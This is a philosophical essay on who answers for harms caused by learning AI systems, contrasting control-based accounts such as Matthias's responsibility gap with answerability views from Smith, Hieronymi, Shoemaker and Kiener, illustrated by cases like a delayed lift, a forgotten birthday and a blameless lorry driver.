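# Answerability as an alternative to control in responsibility for AI-made decisions

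## Responsibility, control and answerability

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and an outcome that makes it fitting to praise her, blame her or ask her to account for it. Many philosophers hold that it requires control, so that a person is responsible only for what she could direct or prevent. This condition is hard to meet for decisions made by artificial intelligence, because software now often acts without anyone approving what it does, and some philosophers conclude that no one is responsible for the resulting harm. Others start from answerability. A person is answerable for something when others can properly ask her to justify it, which may be true even if she had no part in directing it.

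*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a high-rise building whose lifts run on software that learns the occupants' traffic patterns and adjusts itself to shorten their waits. The software leaves an important executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a business meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. No one told the lifts to avoid that floor or approved their doing so, which raises the question of who is responsible.

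### Why learning machines seem to leave no one responsible

The answer "nobody" rests on two conditions: a person is responsible only for what she could direct or prevent (the control condition) and only for what she knew or could have foreseen (the epistemic condition). Matthias combines them in a notion of control that he takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which requires the agent to know the particular facts surrounding her action and to be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

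Ordinary machines fit these conditions well. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility when she switches it on. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is fully responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

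Learning software upsets this arrangement in stages. The author of a conventional program wrote every statement in it and can find and correct a faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights spread over many connections, so engineers have no list of facts or rules to read and must infer its behaviour from tests. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, also removes the boundary between training and use. Lift software, for example, has to keep learning while in use. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the software has to learn to keep idle lifts there, then learn something else when the conference ends. It will make errors while carrying passengers, and its designer has to permit them.

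So the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the executive's half-hour delay. Matthias grants that the manufacturer might prove mathematically that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but he denies that a statistical assurance settles who is responsible for a particular failure. He also rejects human supervision as a remedy, because sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building involve too many variables, changing too fast, for a person to control in real time. In another of his examples, software diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no senior pathologist, and if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the software. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic for society to stop using such machines, so it must face what he named the responsibility gap, in which someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

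The "ought" in that definition matters because many harms that are nobody's fault create no gap. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) gives the example of a storm that destroys a home after everyone has taken reasonable precautions. The owner may want someone to hold responsible, but nobody in the debate thinks she is entitled to one. Da Silva reports a test by Johannes Himmelreich that separates the storm from the lift. On this test, there is a gap if something with at least minimal agency performed the action, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. A human lift attendant who ignored the 34th floor for half an hour would have been answerable for it. If the lift software counts as a minimal agent, the case passes the test.

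A responsibility gap exists only when nobody is responsible, not when the responsible people are merely hard to find. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, nearly two hundred people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the disaster to illustrate what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible but it is hard to work out who is responsible for what.

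The same chapter denies that AI must produce such gaps, and much of the dispute depends on how specifically one describes what a person has to control or foresee. The maker of the lifts knew that a learning system would sometimes leave people waiting, but not that this executive would wait on this floor on this day. Kiener, in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, notes that the epistemic condition, as many scholars understand it, requires some specificity, so knowing that autonomous cars "sometimes hit people" would not satisfy it. He adds that a justified and careful decision to take a risk may not be enough for genuine responsibility when the risk comes true. Yet Matthias allows, in a note, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. Someone can therefore be responsible for putting the lifts into service even if no one is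 responsible for the executive's half-hour wait. Much of the dispute in the later literature is about whether that is enough responsibility.

### Meaningful human control

One response keeps the control condition but relaxes what counts as control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments wanted humans to stay in charge of these weapons but had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, with two necessary conditions for such control.

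Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that it would behave differently if they were different. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately react to her because of what it does.

Their example of a tracking failure is an image classifier that correctly distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Because it responded to the snow rather than the animal, its answers would not have changed as its users' reasons required. Tracing would require someone who could understand this limitation and knew that people would hold her responsible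 for the errors. Someone who understands image classifiers but thinks the errors are another department's business does not meet this condition, and neither does someone who accepts the blame in advance without any idea of how the classifier fails.

This kind of control does not require an operator to approve each act. The reasons that the system tracks may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator. If the owners of the tower wanted short waits on average and accepted an occasional long one, the lift software responded to their reasons even while it left the executive waiting. If someone at the building also understood the system and their own position, the tower was arguably under meaningful human control throughout. Someone who thinks that the software should have given weight to urgent appointments will disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect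 such disputes, because their conditions leave open whose reasons are relevant.

Their account narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Here no one does both, so even on this account there is arguably a responsibility gap. When an organization fails to meet the standard of meaningful human control, the people harmed, like the executive in Matthias's example, have no one to hold responsible.

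### Answerability

Another family of accounts begins with the reasons people owe one another. In *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (2008), Angela Smith described a growing number of philosophers who doubted that moral responsibility requires choice or voluntary control. Her own view drew on T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), she writes that to be morally responsible for something is to be open in principle to demands for justification for it. Scanlon has since moved away from the idea that moral appraisal carries such a demand, but Smith kept it.

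People are answerable only for what they can sensibly be asked to justify. It makes no sense to ask someone to justify her height. "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for explanatory reasons, such as facts about her parents or her childhood, and not for justificatory reasons, the considerations that she takes to count in favour of something. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) states that to answer for an action or attitude is to give reasons that at least purport to justify it.

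Matthias already had this idea. He opens his paper by saying that when we judge a person responsible, we mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a fitting target of reactions such as resentment and praise. He then requires control for both. That requirement seems natural for resentment but much less obvious for the duty to explain oneself, which is where accounts of answerability disagree with him.

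They also differ on what connects a person to what she must answer for. On Smith's view, which can be called judgment-based answerability, she answers only for what reflects her own evaluative judgment. On Kiener's view, strict answerability, she answers for harm that she helped to cause and had a duty to guard against, even if she was not at fault. The long wait for the lift on the 34th floor may reflect nobody's judgment about the executive, so the two views can differ on who, if anyone, must answer for it.

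Answerability is easy to confuse with blame, liability and explainability. The differences show up when one person faces four questions about the same event. Suppose the tower's manager chose the learning lifts, and the executive comes to see her the next morning.

| What the executive asks | What the question concerns | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did you think it acceptable to run the lifts this way? | Answerability | Her justifying reasons, or an admission that she has none |
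| Should I resent you for it? | Blame | Whether she was at fault and lacks an excuse |
| Will you pay for the business I lost? | Liability | The law of the place and any contract |
| What made the lifts go to other floors? | Explainability | Logs and tests of the software |

The manager can owe an answer to the first question even if the other three are settled in her favour. She may reply that every alternative produced longer waits for everybody and that she had put a telephone on each floor for emergencies. This is a justification, which denies that she did anything wrong. Or she may concede that there should have been a telephone and say, plausibly, that the installer assured her there was one. This is an excuse, which admits the wrong but denies that she is to blame for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and lists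 other replies. She can deny that the lifts caused the loss, say that her role did not require her to guard against such losses, or apologise. She can be blamed only if no justification or excuse is available. Her guilt therefore cannot be settled until she has answered, so being answerable is not a mild form of being guilty.

Liability is a person's exposure to legal sanction or to a duty to pay compensation. Matthias deliberately treats it together with moral responsibility, which makes the gap he describes look wider than it is to someone who mainly wants an answer. In practice, liability and answerability can occur separately. An insurer can pay the executive without justifying anything, and the manager can explain her reasons fully and honestly in a country where nobody owes the executive any money.

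Explainability is the degree to which someone can describe the causes of a system's output. An engineer might show that the software had learned to expect little traffic on the 34th floor at that hour. That would explain what caused the lift's movements, but not why anyone thought it acceptable to rely on such software. The manager can give her reasons for installing the lifts even if no engineer can reconstruct what the software did, and Baum and colleagues hold that people are still entitled to an answer when the technical explanation is missing.

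Standing determines who has that entitlement. Baum and colleagues describe it as a power that lets certain people or bodies oblige someone to reply when they ask a question. The executive plausibly has it, and so might the building's owners. A stranger who reads about the incident in a newspaper probably does not, however good his question. *Why Blame?* quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's complaint that moral philosophy has left the question "Who can say what to whom?" largely unexplored. Standing matters little in Smith's account, which requires only that a demand for justification would be intelligible, even if nobody is in a position to make it. But a person harmed by an organization needs to know whether she may make the demand herself.

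A serious worry is that answerability offers too little. Da Silva observes that it is not obvious that an explanation can fill a gap in culpability where people need redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability as a relation in which a forum, the body that is owed an account, can request information from an agent, discuss it with the agent and sanction the agent. He holds that there is no accountability without the sanction, so a manager who explains herself but faces no consequences has not been accountable to anybody. Answerability does not claim to deliver compensation or punishment. Kiener locates its value in a conversation between people who treat each other as equals and believe they owe answers. If no one can take part in that conversation, people lose something that a payment does not replace. The loss is slight when a lift is late, but it could be great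 for Matthias's patient with a mistaken cancer diagnosis.

### Organizations run by AI

In the tower, one system learns and people staff the rest of the building. An AI-run organization is one where AI systems make most operating decisions without a person approving each of them. Software might set prices, order stock, reply to customers and choose suppliers, while a few people own the business, set its aims or sign its accounts. An AI-run organization can still have human directors, because the definition concerns only operating decisions.

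The executive's problem arises throughout such an organization. In the lift case, a manager close to the decision had at least chosen the system. In an AI-run organization, one AI system may have selected another, and the nearest human choice may be a broad instruction given months earlier. Little existing theory covers this situation. The account by Baum and colleagues concerns a single person supervising one or more AI agents, and they state that it does not yet extend to supervision by an institution.

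One question is whether answerability can replace control, so that a person properly answers for an AI's decision that she neither directed nor could have prevented. Another is whether an AI-run organization can have answerable people when no human steers each decision. Even if the answer to the first is yes, the answer to the second could be no. Answerability might not require control over individual decisions but still require someone with reasons to give and the authority to act on complaints, and an organization could be built so that nobody fits that description.

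### Five questions for practical cases

A philosopher can stipulate who knew what in an example, but cases involving companies and regulators are messier, and asking the same questions each time makes them easier to judge. The first three questions below follow from a remark by the philosopher Gary Watson, taken up in Macnamara's *Holding others responsible*, that responsibility has three places because someone is responsible to others for something. The last two concern whether the person can give an answer worth having.

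1. Who is asked? A demand for reasons has to reach a person who can understand it and reply. If the executive's complaint goes from the building to the installer and from the installer to the software company, several people may each be answerable in theory while no one replies. Naming the person also shows whether she had any real connection with the decision or merely occupied a convenient post.

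2. Who may ask? Kun mentions managers who review developers, citizens who vote, and regulators who audit companies, and these people can demand quite different things. The person harmed is often the one with the least power to insist. Baum and colleagues accept that records which anyone could inspect are not enough, since those affected also need recognized standing and the resources to use it.

3. What is the answer about? The manager can say little about why the lifts passed the 34th floor that morning, but she can say a good deal about her choice of system, the instructions that she gave and what she did after the complaint. The control condition bites hardest on the single decision. An answer about the choice of system may be perfectly adequate, or it may be a way of changing the subject, and one cannot tell which without first settling what the demand was for.

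4. Which reasons can she reach? She needs access to her own reasons and, for many questions, to some record of what the system did and on what basis. Quantity does not help: Baum and colleagues say that a system fails their test if it produces a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read. A person who can only repeat what the software reports about itself is closer to a messenger than to someone who justifies a decision.

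5. What can she change or repair? An account of past conduct is worth more if it can alter what happens next, and Kun accordingly places updates to the AI system at the end of his accountability process. The question also protects the person who answers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a legal analysis by Fink of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the article that requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Fink warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", who absorbs responsibility for failures that she cannot realistically prevent. If the tower's manager can neither adjust the lifts nor switch them off, nor offer the executive anything beyond her regrets, then her answer is mainly of use to whoever gave her the job.

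## The forgotten birthday: answering for what one did not choose

Angela Smith once forgot a close friend's birthday. She had not decided to ignore it, but she and her friend both felt that she owed an apology. Smith built *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) around this lapse. It is a difficult case for the control condition because it is so ordinary. If the friend can ask her to answer for something she neither chose nor controlled, then answerability does not always require control.

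### From the lapse to a judgment

Smith proposes that evaluative judgment, rather than choice, connects her to the lapse. Williams (2018), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, uses the birthday to explain that what a person forgets shows something about how much it matters to her. It may matter less to her than a family crisis or a love affair. She need not have put this ranking into words or noticed it. Smith uses "judgment" broadly, for a person's evaluation of the world and her place in it, so a judgment need not be a thought that she has at a particular moment.

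Her argument has five steps:

1. What a person believes, feels, notices and forgets generally depends on her judgments about what is important and what she has reason to do.
2. Reasons count for or against judgments, so it makes sense to ask a person to defend them.
3. It therefore makes sense to ask her to defend whatever depends on her judgments, and to admit fault if she cannot.
4. To be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to that request.
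5. Forgetting the birthday depended on a judgment about how much the friend or the day mattered, so Smith is responsible for forgetting it.

None of the steps involves choice. For Smith, choice matters only as evidence that something expresses a person's judgments. If someone's arm knocks over a glass, it helps to know whether she meant to do it, because an unintended movement may express nothing about her judgments. A belief or a resentment expresses a judgment directly, so there is no need to look for a choice behind it.

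Step 1 is a normative claim, not a causal one. It says that an attitude should change when the judgment behind it changes, even though in real people it sometimes doesn't. Smith's example is a man who believes that household spiders are harmless. He ought not to be afraid of them, and if he is, his fear conflicts with his belief and he has something to sort out. Thirst can't conflict with a person's beliefs in this way. Smith calls her theory the rational relations view because of this normative link between attitudes and judgments. The link also means the friend could complain either that Smith's priorities are wrong or that they are good but the lapse failed to match them.

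### Scanlon and Hieronymi on what we can ask about

Much of this comes from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, which describes judgment-sensitive attitudes, such as beliefs, fears and intentions. An ideally rational person would have these attitudes when, and only when, she judged that there was sufficient reason for them. Real people fall short of this ideal, but Scanlon does not require that a person controlled her attitude, or even could have, to be responsible for it. It is enough that attitudes of that kind are in principle "under the control of reason". *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (Levy 2005), a critique of Scanlon and Smith, notes that Scanlon does consider control when asking whether it is fair to burden someone with sanctions. Scanlon keeps that question separate from whether she is responsible.

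Pamela Hieronymi also separates responsibility from choice, and she explains more exactly when it is appropriate to ask for reasons. She begins with belief, which we do not choose. A person cannot believe that she is popular just because the belief would cheer her up; she needs considerations that bear on whether it is true. Yet others can still ask why she believes it. Hieronymi (2008) argues in *Responsibility for Believing* that to believe something is to have settled for oneself the question of whether it is so, and to intend something is to have settled the question of whether to do it. Anyone who has settled a question can be expected to give her reasons for settling it that way, if she had any.

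She takes a test from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe. If someone asks how much money is in your pocket, "None" is an answer, but "I have no pockets" shows that the question assumed something false. In the same way, "For no reason" answers the question "Why did you do that?", but "I didn't know I was doing it" rejects the question.

By this test the birthday case is harder than it looks. If the friend asks, "Why did you let the day pass without a word?", Smith can truthfully say that she did not know she was doing so, and that ends the matter. But Smith does have a view about how much her friend matters, and the friend can still ask how the forgotten day fits with it. On this reading Smith answers only for the state of mind behind the lapse, though she herself holds that she answers for the lapse too. The difference is small when the state of mind and the lapse belong to the same person.

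### Levy's defence of choice

Levy calls himself a volitionist, meaning he thinks a person is responsible only for what she has directly or indirectly chosen. He agrees that our attitudes express our judgments, and that some of these are contemptible. But he thinks Scanlon and Smith fail to distinguish being bad from being blameworthy.

Levy's main example is Phineas Gage, a sober and hardworking man until an explosion sent an iron rod through his skull and left him dissolute. On Scanlon's view, if such a change is permanent and the person does not reject his new attitudes, they are his and he is responsible for them. Levy thinks Gage became disagreeable without becoming blameworthy. He then imagines a neuroscientist who alters a man's character for the worse and may or may not reverse the operation. Whether the man is to blame today would depend on whether she reverses it tomorrow, and perhaps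 even on whether her fridge preserves the tissue she removed. This is a serious problem for a theory that makes responsibility depend so heavily on permanence. It is less of a problem for the birthday case, since nobody had interfered with Smith's brain.

Susan Wolf raised a related worry about theories that trace responsibility to a person's "real self". Defective tyres and earthquakes also have bad qualities that show in what they do, so assessing someone's qualities seems too shallow to count as blame. Smith answers by recalling a yearly check-up with her school doctor at which she failed a hearing test. She was mortified, but nobody could have reproached her for it. Moral criticism is different because it calls on the person criticised to justify herself, explain, or admit that she was at fault, which no one demands of a tyre.

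Levy thinks this demand only looks forward. Asking someone to justify a nasty attitude draws her attention to a flaw she can now correct. Once she knows about the flaw, she may be responsible for what she does next, but it does not follow that she was responsible all along. The forgotten birthday does not fit this analysis well. The friend's complaint is about a day that has already passed, and she would have the same complaint even if she were about to emigrate and expected no more birthday calls.

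Smith's apology also seems to look back, but Levy explains it differently. He compares it to that of a passenger who steps on someone's foot in a crowded subway and says "Sorry, I lost my balance". The passenger is apologising in order to make clear that there was no choice and no malice. Levy thinks Smith owed her friend this kind of apology, unless she could reasonably have been expected to do something that would have helped her remember. He adds that people who apologise for forgetting usually mention how busy they were, and so deny that the lapse reflects what they care about. If that is true of Smith, her own theory implies that she was not responsible, and her example fails.

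Levy is right that the lapse alone does not establish a judgment. Someone ill or exhausted enough can forget a person she loves, and then the forgetting shows very little about her. But being busy can also be an answer in Smith's sense. Someone who says "My father was in hospital" is explaining the lapse by her priorities and defending them, since she gave her attention to her father and would do so again. Whether the lapse reflected her priorities depends on the facts, and the friend may have to ask.

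Levy's best argument is about the phrase "in principle". If the steering wheel comes off a car, the fact that cars in general can be steered does not give the driver partial control. Levy says the same about attitudes. If control matters, its absence in the actual case matters; if control does not matter, Scanlon should not appeal to a kind of control that the person lacks. Scanlon's wording invites this objection, but Smith can avoid it by saying that judgment, not any form of control, connects people to their attitudes.

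*Reflection and Responsibility* (Hieronymi 2014) points out that controlling something is itself a thing we do. If we were responsible for our actions only because we controlled them, we would have to be responsible for the controlling as well, and the explanation would never end. Levy can reply that responsibility ultimately rests on acts of choice, even though nobody chose to be able to choose. So the regress does not refute him, but it does mean he has to end the explanation somewhere, as Smith does at judgment.

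Levy and Smith also disagree partly about what responsibility opens a person up to. Levy defines responsibility by whether attitudes such as resentment and indignation are justified. Smith prefers to ask whether someone is open in principle to moral appraisal, partly because other facts affect whether a reaction is justified. If the friend had forgotten Smith's birthday every year, the friend might have no business being indignant, but Smith would be responsible for the same things. Rudy-Hiller's *It's (almost) all about desert* traces the most basic disagreement in this literature to the role of deserved harm. It is natural to insist that a person had a choice if holding her responsible means thinking that she deserves to suffer something, but less natural if it means asking for her reasons.

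Levy says that if someone has inadvertently brought about a bad state of affairs that she can still put right, he will not blame her, but he may well ask her to justify or change it. He does not count this as moral responsibility, but it is a large concession for anyone who mainly wants to know who owes an answer.

### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza, from whom Matthias took his notion of control, defend a form of it that comes close to Smith's condition. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. Their example is a driver who steers to the right without realising that the car could not have gone any other way. They think she is responsible for the turn because she still guided the car. On their view, responsibility depends on guidance control, which a person has when her action comes from a mechanism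 that responds to reasons and is her own. Unlike Matthias's version, it does not require a free choice among alternatives.

As Williams sets out the theory, a mechanism is any process that produces action, such as ordinary deliberation or a well-formed habit. For a person to be responsible, the mechanism must respond to reasons fairly reliably. It need not do so perfectly, because if it had to, nobody could be responsible for doing wrong. The mechanism must also be her own, which means that as she grew up, she came to see herself as the source of what it produces and to accept that others may resent her for it. These beliefs must rest on appropriate evidence, so that nobody can implant them. A person acting under hypnosis fails this ownership condition even if the hypnotist makes her respond sensibly to reasons.

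Arguably Smith had guidance control over forgetting the birthday. If she would have remembered had her friend been turning forty and giving a large party, then the mechanism that keeps dates in her mind responds to reasons, though unevenly, and it is her own. A defender of control could therefore accept her verdict without accepting her theory, so "control or no control" is too crude a description of the dispute. Levy would still object, because he thinks responsibility also requires that Smith knew what she was doing or was to blame for not knowing.

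Some difference remains, because Smith asks whether the lapse reflects a judgment that the person can defend, whereas Fischer and Ravizza ask what sort of process produced it. Williams thinks that talk of mechanisms makes reasoning sound like something that happens inside a person instead of something she does, and that nobody has clearly explained how to tell one mechanism from another. If the same habit leads Smith to remember her work appointments but forget her friends' birthdays, it is unclear whether this is one fairly reliable mechanism or two, one of them bad, and the answer might determine whether she had control.

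### One kind of responsibility or three

Smith holds that being morally responsible is just being open to a request for reasons. Shoemaker (2011) argued that there are three kinds of responsibility, and that Scanlon and those who follow him conflate two of them and neglect the third. Attributability is the relation between a person and what expresses her character, and it supports assessments such as "cowardly" or "generous". Answerability concerns the reasons she takes to justify what she does. Accountability makes her open to resentment and sanctions if she flouts the demands of a relationship. *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker's later book, matches these kinds, in order, with three things we assess in people: character, judgment, and regard.

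Shoemaker uses the example of a serial killer's mother, who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him, to show that attributability can occur without answerability. Shoemaker thinks it pointless to ask her to justify her caring, although it reveals a great deal about who she is. Smith doubts that the mother loves her son for no reason. A woman who gave the boy up at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel this love, and people asked to defend such attachments usually point to a shared history. But Smith admits that she cannot prove that all attachments rest on judgments, and that examples will not settle the matter.

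She has a better reply. If a trait is attributable to someone, in the sense that matters for responsibility, whenever it is deep and explains their conduct, then a person with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder is responsible for her compulsions, and we don't think she is. Someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital will take it back on learning that Joe has the disorder. They would have no reason to take it back unless calling Joe a coward implied that he could answer for staying away.

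Shoemaker illustrates the difference between answerability and accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, although they are her least favourite flowers and she has dropped heavy hints about what she would like. She gives up hinting and is privately disappointed. In the other, she finds proof that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says she holds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

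Smith thinks the affairs are simply worse. She changes the anniversary story so that Martha finally loses patience and resentfully tells George that she does not like carnations. George and what he did are the same in both versions, and it would be strange if Martha's resentment gave him a new kind of responsibility. This seems right about George, but it does not show that severe sanctions never need a further condition, and Smith allows that legal punishment may have conditions of its own.

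The forgotten birthday is closer to the carnations example than to the affairs example, so both Smith and Shoemaker could say that Smith was answerable for it. They would disagree about what follows if she had no good answer. On Smith's view, resentment can be a fitting response to anyone who owes reasons, and how much of it is fair depends on what the person did and to whom. On Shoemaker's view, someone in an organization might in theory owe reasons for a decision without being accountable for it. Neither is discussing accountability in Kun's institutional sense.

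### Handing the decision to an AI

Suppose that after this embarrassment, Smith tells an AI assistant to keep track of birthdays and send a warm message to everyone who matters to her. The assistant goes through her correspondence, finds that she and this friend have hardly written to each other for a year, and leaves the friend off the list, so the friend hears nothing for the second year running.

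The two lapses look alike to the friend. But if Smith's account of the first is correct, it reflected her own sense of what mattered, while the second reflects a ranking that she never saw and might have rejected at once. If the friend asks, "Why did you leave me out?", Smith can again reply that she did not know she was doing so. The year before, the friend could still have pressed the question because the lapse showed something about Smith's priorities. This time the friend has no such basis, because the omission does not come from any judgment of Smith's about the friend.

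The friend can still ask Smith why she handed over the birthdays at all, which was a decision and perhaps a revealing one, and why she did not type in a list of names. The friend can also ask why Smith never looked at what the assistant had sent. Dropping the control condition makes a difference to this last question, because Smith did not choose not to look; it never crossed her mind. On her own theory, what never crosses a person's mind can show what she takes to be important, so Smith answers for this neglect as she did for the first lapse. Levy would first ask whether she could reasonably have been expected to check.

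Believers in control and their opponents are closer on the decision to delegate. Levy borrows Gary Watson's example of a doctor who accepts the role knowing what skills it requires. She cannot excuse the harm she does by saying she lacked the skill, because she could have declined the role. Someone who knowingly takes charge of a system she cannot steer is in much the same position, so both sides can agree that she answers for taking it on.

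Answerability is harder to establish for a particular decision. Suppose the director of a letting agency tells an AI system to fill the flats with reliable tenants, and it turns down a nurse because she has moved house often. Hieronymi holds that a person is answerable for a state of affairs only if she intended it or foresaw it as a consequence of something she intended. The director did not intend or foresee that this nurse would be refused. But the director probably did foresee that the system would refuse some good tenants, and she answers for that. The nurse can ask how many such mistakes the agency was prepared to accept and what it did to catch them. She cannot get the director's reasons for refusing her, because the director had none, and the system's log would not supply any.

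It would be different if the director had told the system to refuse anyone who had moved three times in five years. The refusal would apply her own judgment about such people, and she would have to defend it to the nurse. An uncomfortable consequence is that the vaguer a director's instructions are, the less she has to answer for in any single case, although she does have to answer for being vague.

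The nurse cannot put her question to the software either. Tollon (2022) argues in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* that AI systems are exempt from all three of Shoemaker's kinds of responsibility because they are the wrong kind of agent. Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not make the director responsible for the refusal. The system may respond to reasons quite reliably, but it is not the director's own mechanism. Signing a statement that she "owns" its decisions would not make it hers, since she would have no good evidence that she was the source of them.

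A badly behaved dog may be a closer parallel to the director's case than a forgotten birthday. Hieronymi observes that people are open to criticism for their dog's behaviour, their worn-out brakes or the state of their flat, even when no particular decision of theirs led to it. These things fall within a person's jurisdiction because she can affect them through her actions and others rightly expect her to. The director's software might fall within hers. But jurisdiction includes the ability to affect the thing, so this idea brings back a modest form of control, about as much as an owner has over a dog on a lead. Hieronymi also remarks in a note that someone can be responsible for a state of affairs that did not result from her actions or decisions, because she had obligations concerning it. Such an obligation does not depend on the director's judgment about the nurse and has to come from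 somewhere else, such as her role.

An AI-run organization may have no one who can answer for a decision. For example, the agency's system may have since passed the screening of applicants to another company's software, and the director who wrote the original instruction may have left without anyone taking over her duties. The nurse can ask for reasons without showing that anyone controlled the refusal. But she still needs someone whose judgment is behind the refusal or the arrangement that produced it, or someone whose job was to look after it, and dropping the control condition does not provide such a person.

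## The blameless lorry driver: answering without fault

The director of the letting agency had no reasons of her own for refusing the nurse, but her job may have obliged her to guard against such refusals. Anyone who drives a lorry likewise has to guard against hitting people, whatever he thinks of them. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. This case is harder for answerability than the forgotten birthday, because the child's death reflects none of the driver's priorities, whereas Smith's lapse reflected hers. If he must still answer for the death, people might also have to answer for an AI's decision that reflects nobody's judgment.

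### The lorry driver paradox

Bernard Williams used the driver to identify a feeling he called agent-regret. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) describes it as distress that people supposedly feel about the bad consequences of acts for which they are causally but not morally responsible. In Sussman's version, the driver is sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him. Williams still expects him to feel something like self-reproach. A passenger might be just as sad about the death, but she could not wish that she had taken another road, because she was not driving.

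That discussion takes the driver's innocence for granted and asks what he feels. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) uses the same accident to ask what he owes. It builds a paradox from three claims that are plausible one by one but cannot all be true. One can set out the conflict like this:

1. The driver was not at fault. He could not have foreseen the accident, he could not prevent it when it happened, and his conduct showed no other flaw.
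2. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she was at fault in some way.
3. The driver is morally responsible for the child's death.

Careful drivers do sometimes kill people, and this case is about one of those accidents. Some people will still want to reject the first claim, that the driver was not at fault. Perhaps he should have slowed down beside the parked cars, or noticed the ball that rolled out a second before the child. In many real accidents they would be right.

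Many others give up the third claim, for the reasons listed under the first. They then have to explain what is wrong with a driver who tells the child's parents that the accident has nothing to do with him. Kiener gives up the second claim. He holds that the driver is genuinely responsible without being at fault, because he owes an answer even though he does not deserve blame.

### Causing a harm and having to guard against it

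Kiener states in *AI and Responsibility* that a person owes such an answer if she caused the harm and had a prospective obligation to guard against harm of that type. The driver meets both conditions, since he ran over the child and everyone who operates a vehicle is obliged to guard against collisions.

Each clause excludes people whom nobody would think of asking. A second driver in the next lane had the same obligation but did not hit the child. A postman who delivers a letter that ruins a marriage has contributed to the ruin, but his job does not oblige him to guard against it. People are obliged to avoid causing particular types of harm, not all harm.

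The driver can fully meet his obligation to guard against a harm and still be answerable if it happens, which is why Kiener calls this answerability strict. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for answerability, so it leaves open whether Smith was answerable for the birthday on other grounds.

The driver's answer may be very short. Kiener suggests "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control". This gives the parents the essential facts and assures them that he meant no harm. In a note, Kiener adds that the driver owes the parents an answer even if they already know everything that happened and that he took care. A crash investigator's report might contain every fact the driver could tell them, but they are entitled to hear from him that he was careful, and may need to.

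### Why the driver may not walk away

The argument for this view starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that when someone fails to act on a reason, even justifiably, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Suppose a mother has good reason to take her children to the beach but has to work that day. Gardner holds that once the day is over, she still has reason to take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. Kiener agrees, because someone who dismissed every reason that she had failed to meet would not be taking herself seriously as a moral agent.

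This seems not to help with the driver, who met his obligation and so has left nothing undone. Kiener replies that a gap remains between what the driver's precautions were meant to achieve and what happened. This is the weakest point in the argument, because falling short of an aim does not in general leave anyone owing anything, as when someone waters her own tomatoes carefully and they die.

Gardner's own idea is a better basis. The driver had a reason to brake earlier, because a child was about to run out. He could not have known this, but people can have reasons they do not know about. Someone about to drink petrol that she takes for gin has a reason to put the glass down. The driver blamelessly failed to act on his reason, so on Gardner's view it is still a reason to do the next best thing.

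Kiener begins by arguing that the driver must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. Andrew Cornford calls such behaviour callous and Susan Wolf calls it appalling. It would disrespect the parents and add a second injury, which philosophers call expressive harm, to their loss.

Answering the parents avoids this in two ways. The driver and the parents were strangers until the accident connected them, and by answering he recognises the connection. The accident also harmed the parents far more than the driver. Their right to question him cannot make up for that, but it gives them an advantage over him in one respect.

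Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver, though he does not claim to have proved it, so his case depends on whether it explains this better than the alternatives do. One alternative is that the accident gave the driver new duties without making him responsible for anything. A woman who sees the crash from the pavement also acquires duties, such as calling an ambulance and telling the police what she saw, but nobody infers that she is responsible for the death. The driver's duty to speak to the parents may be an extra duty of the same kind, which decency requires of whoever was at the wheel.

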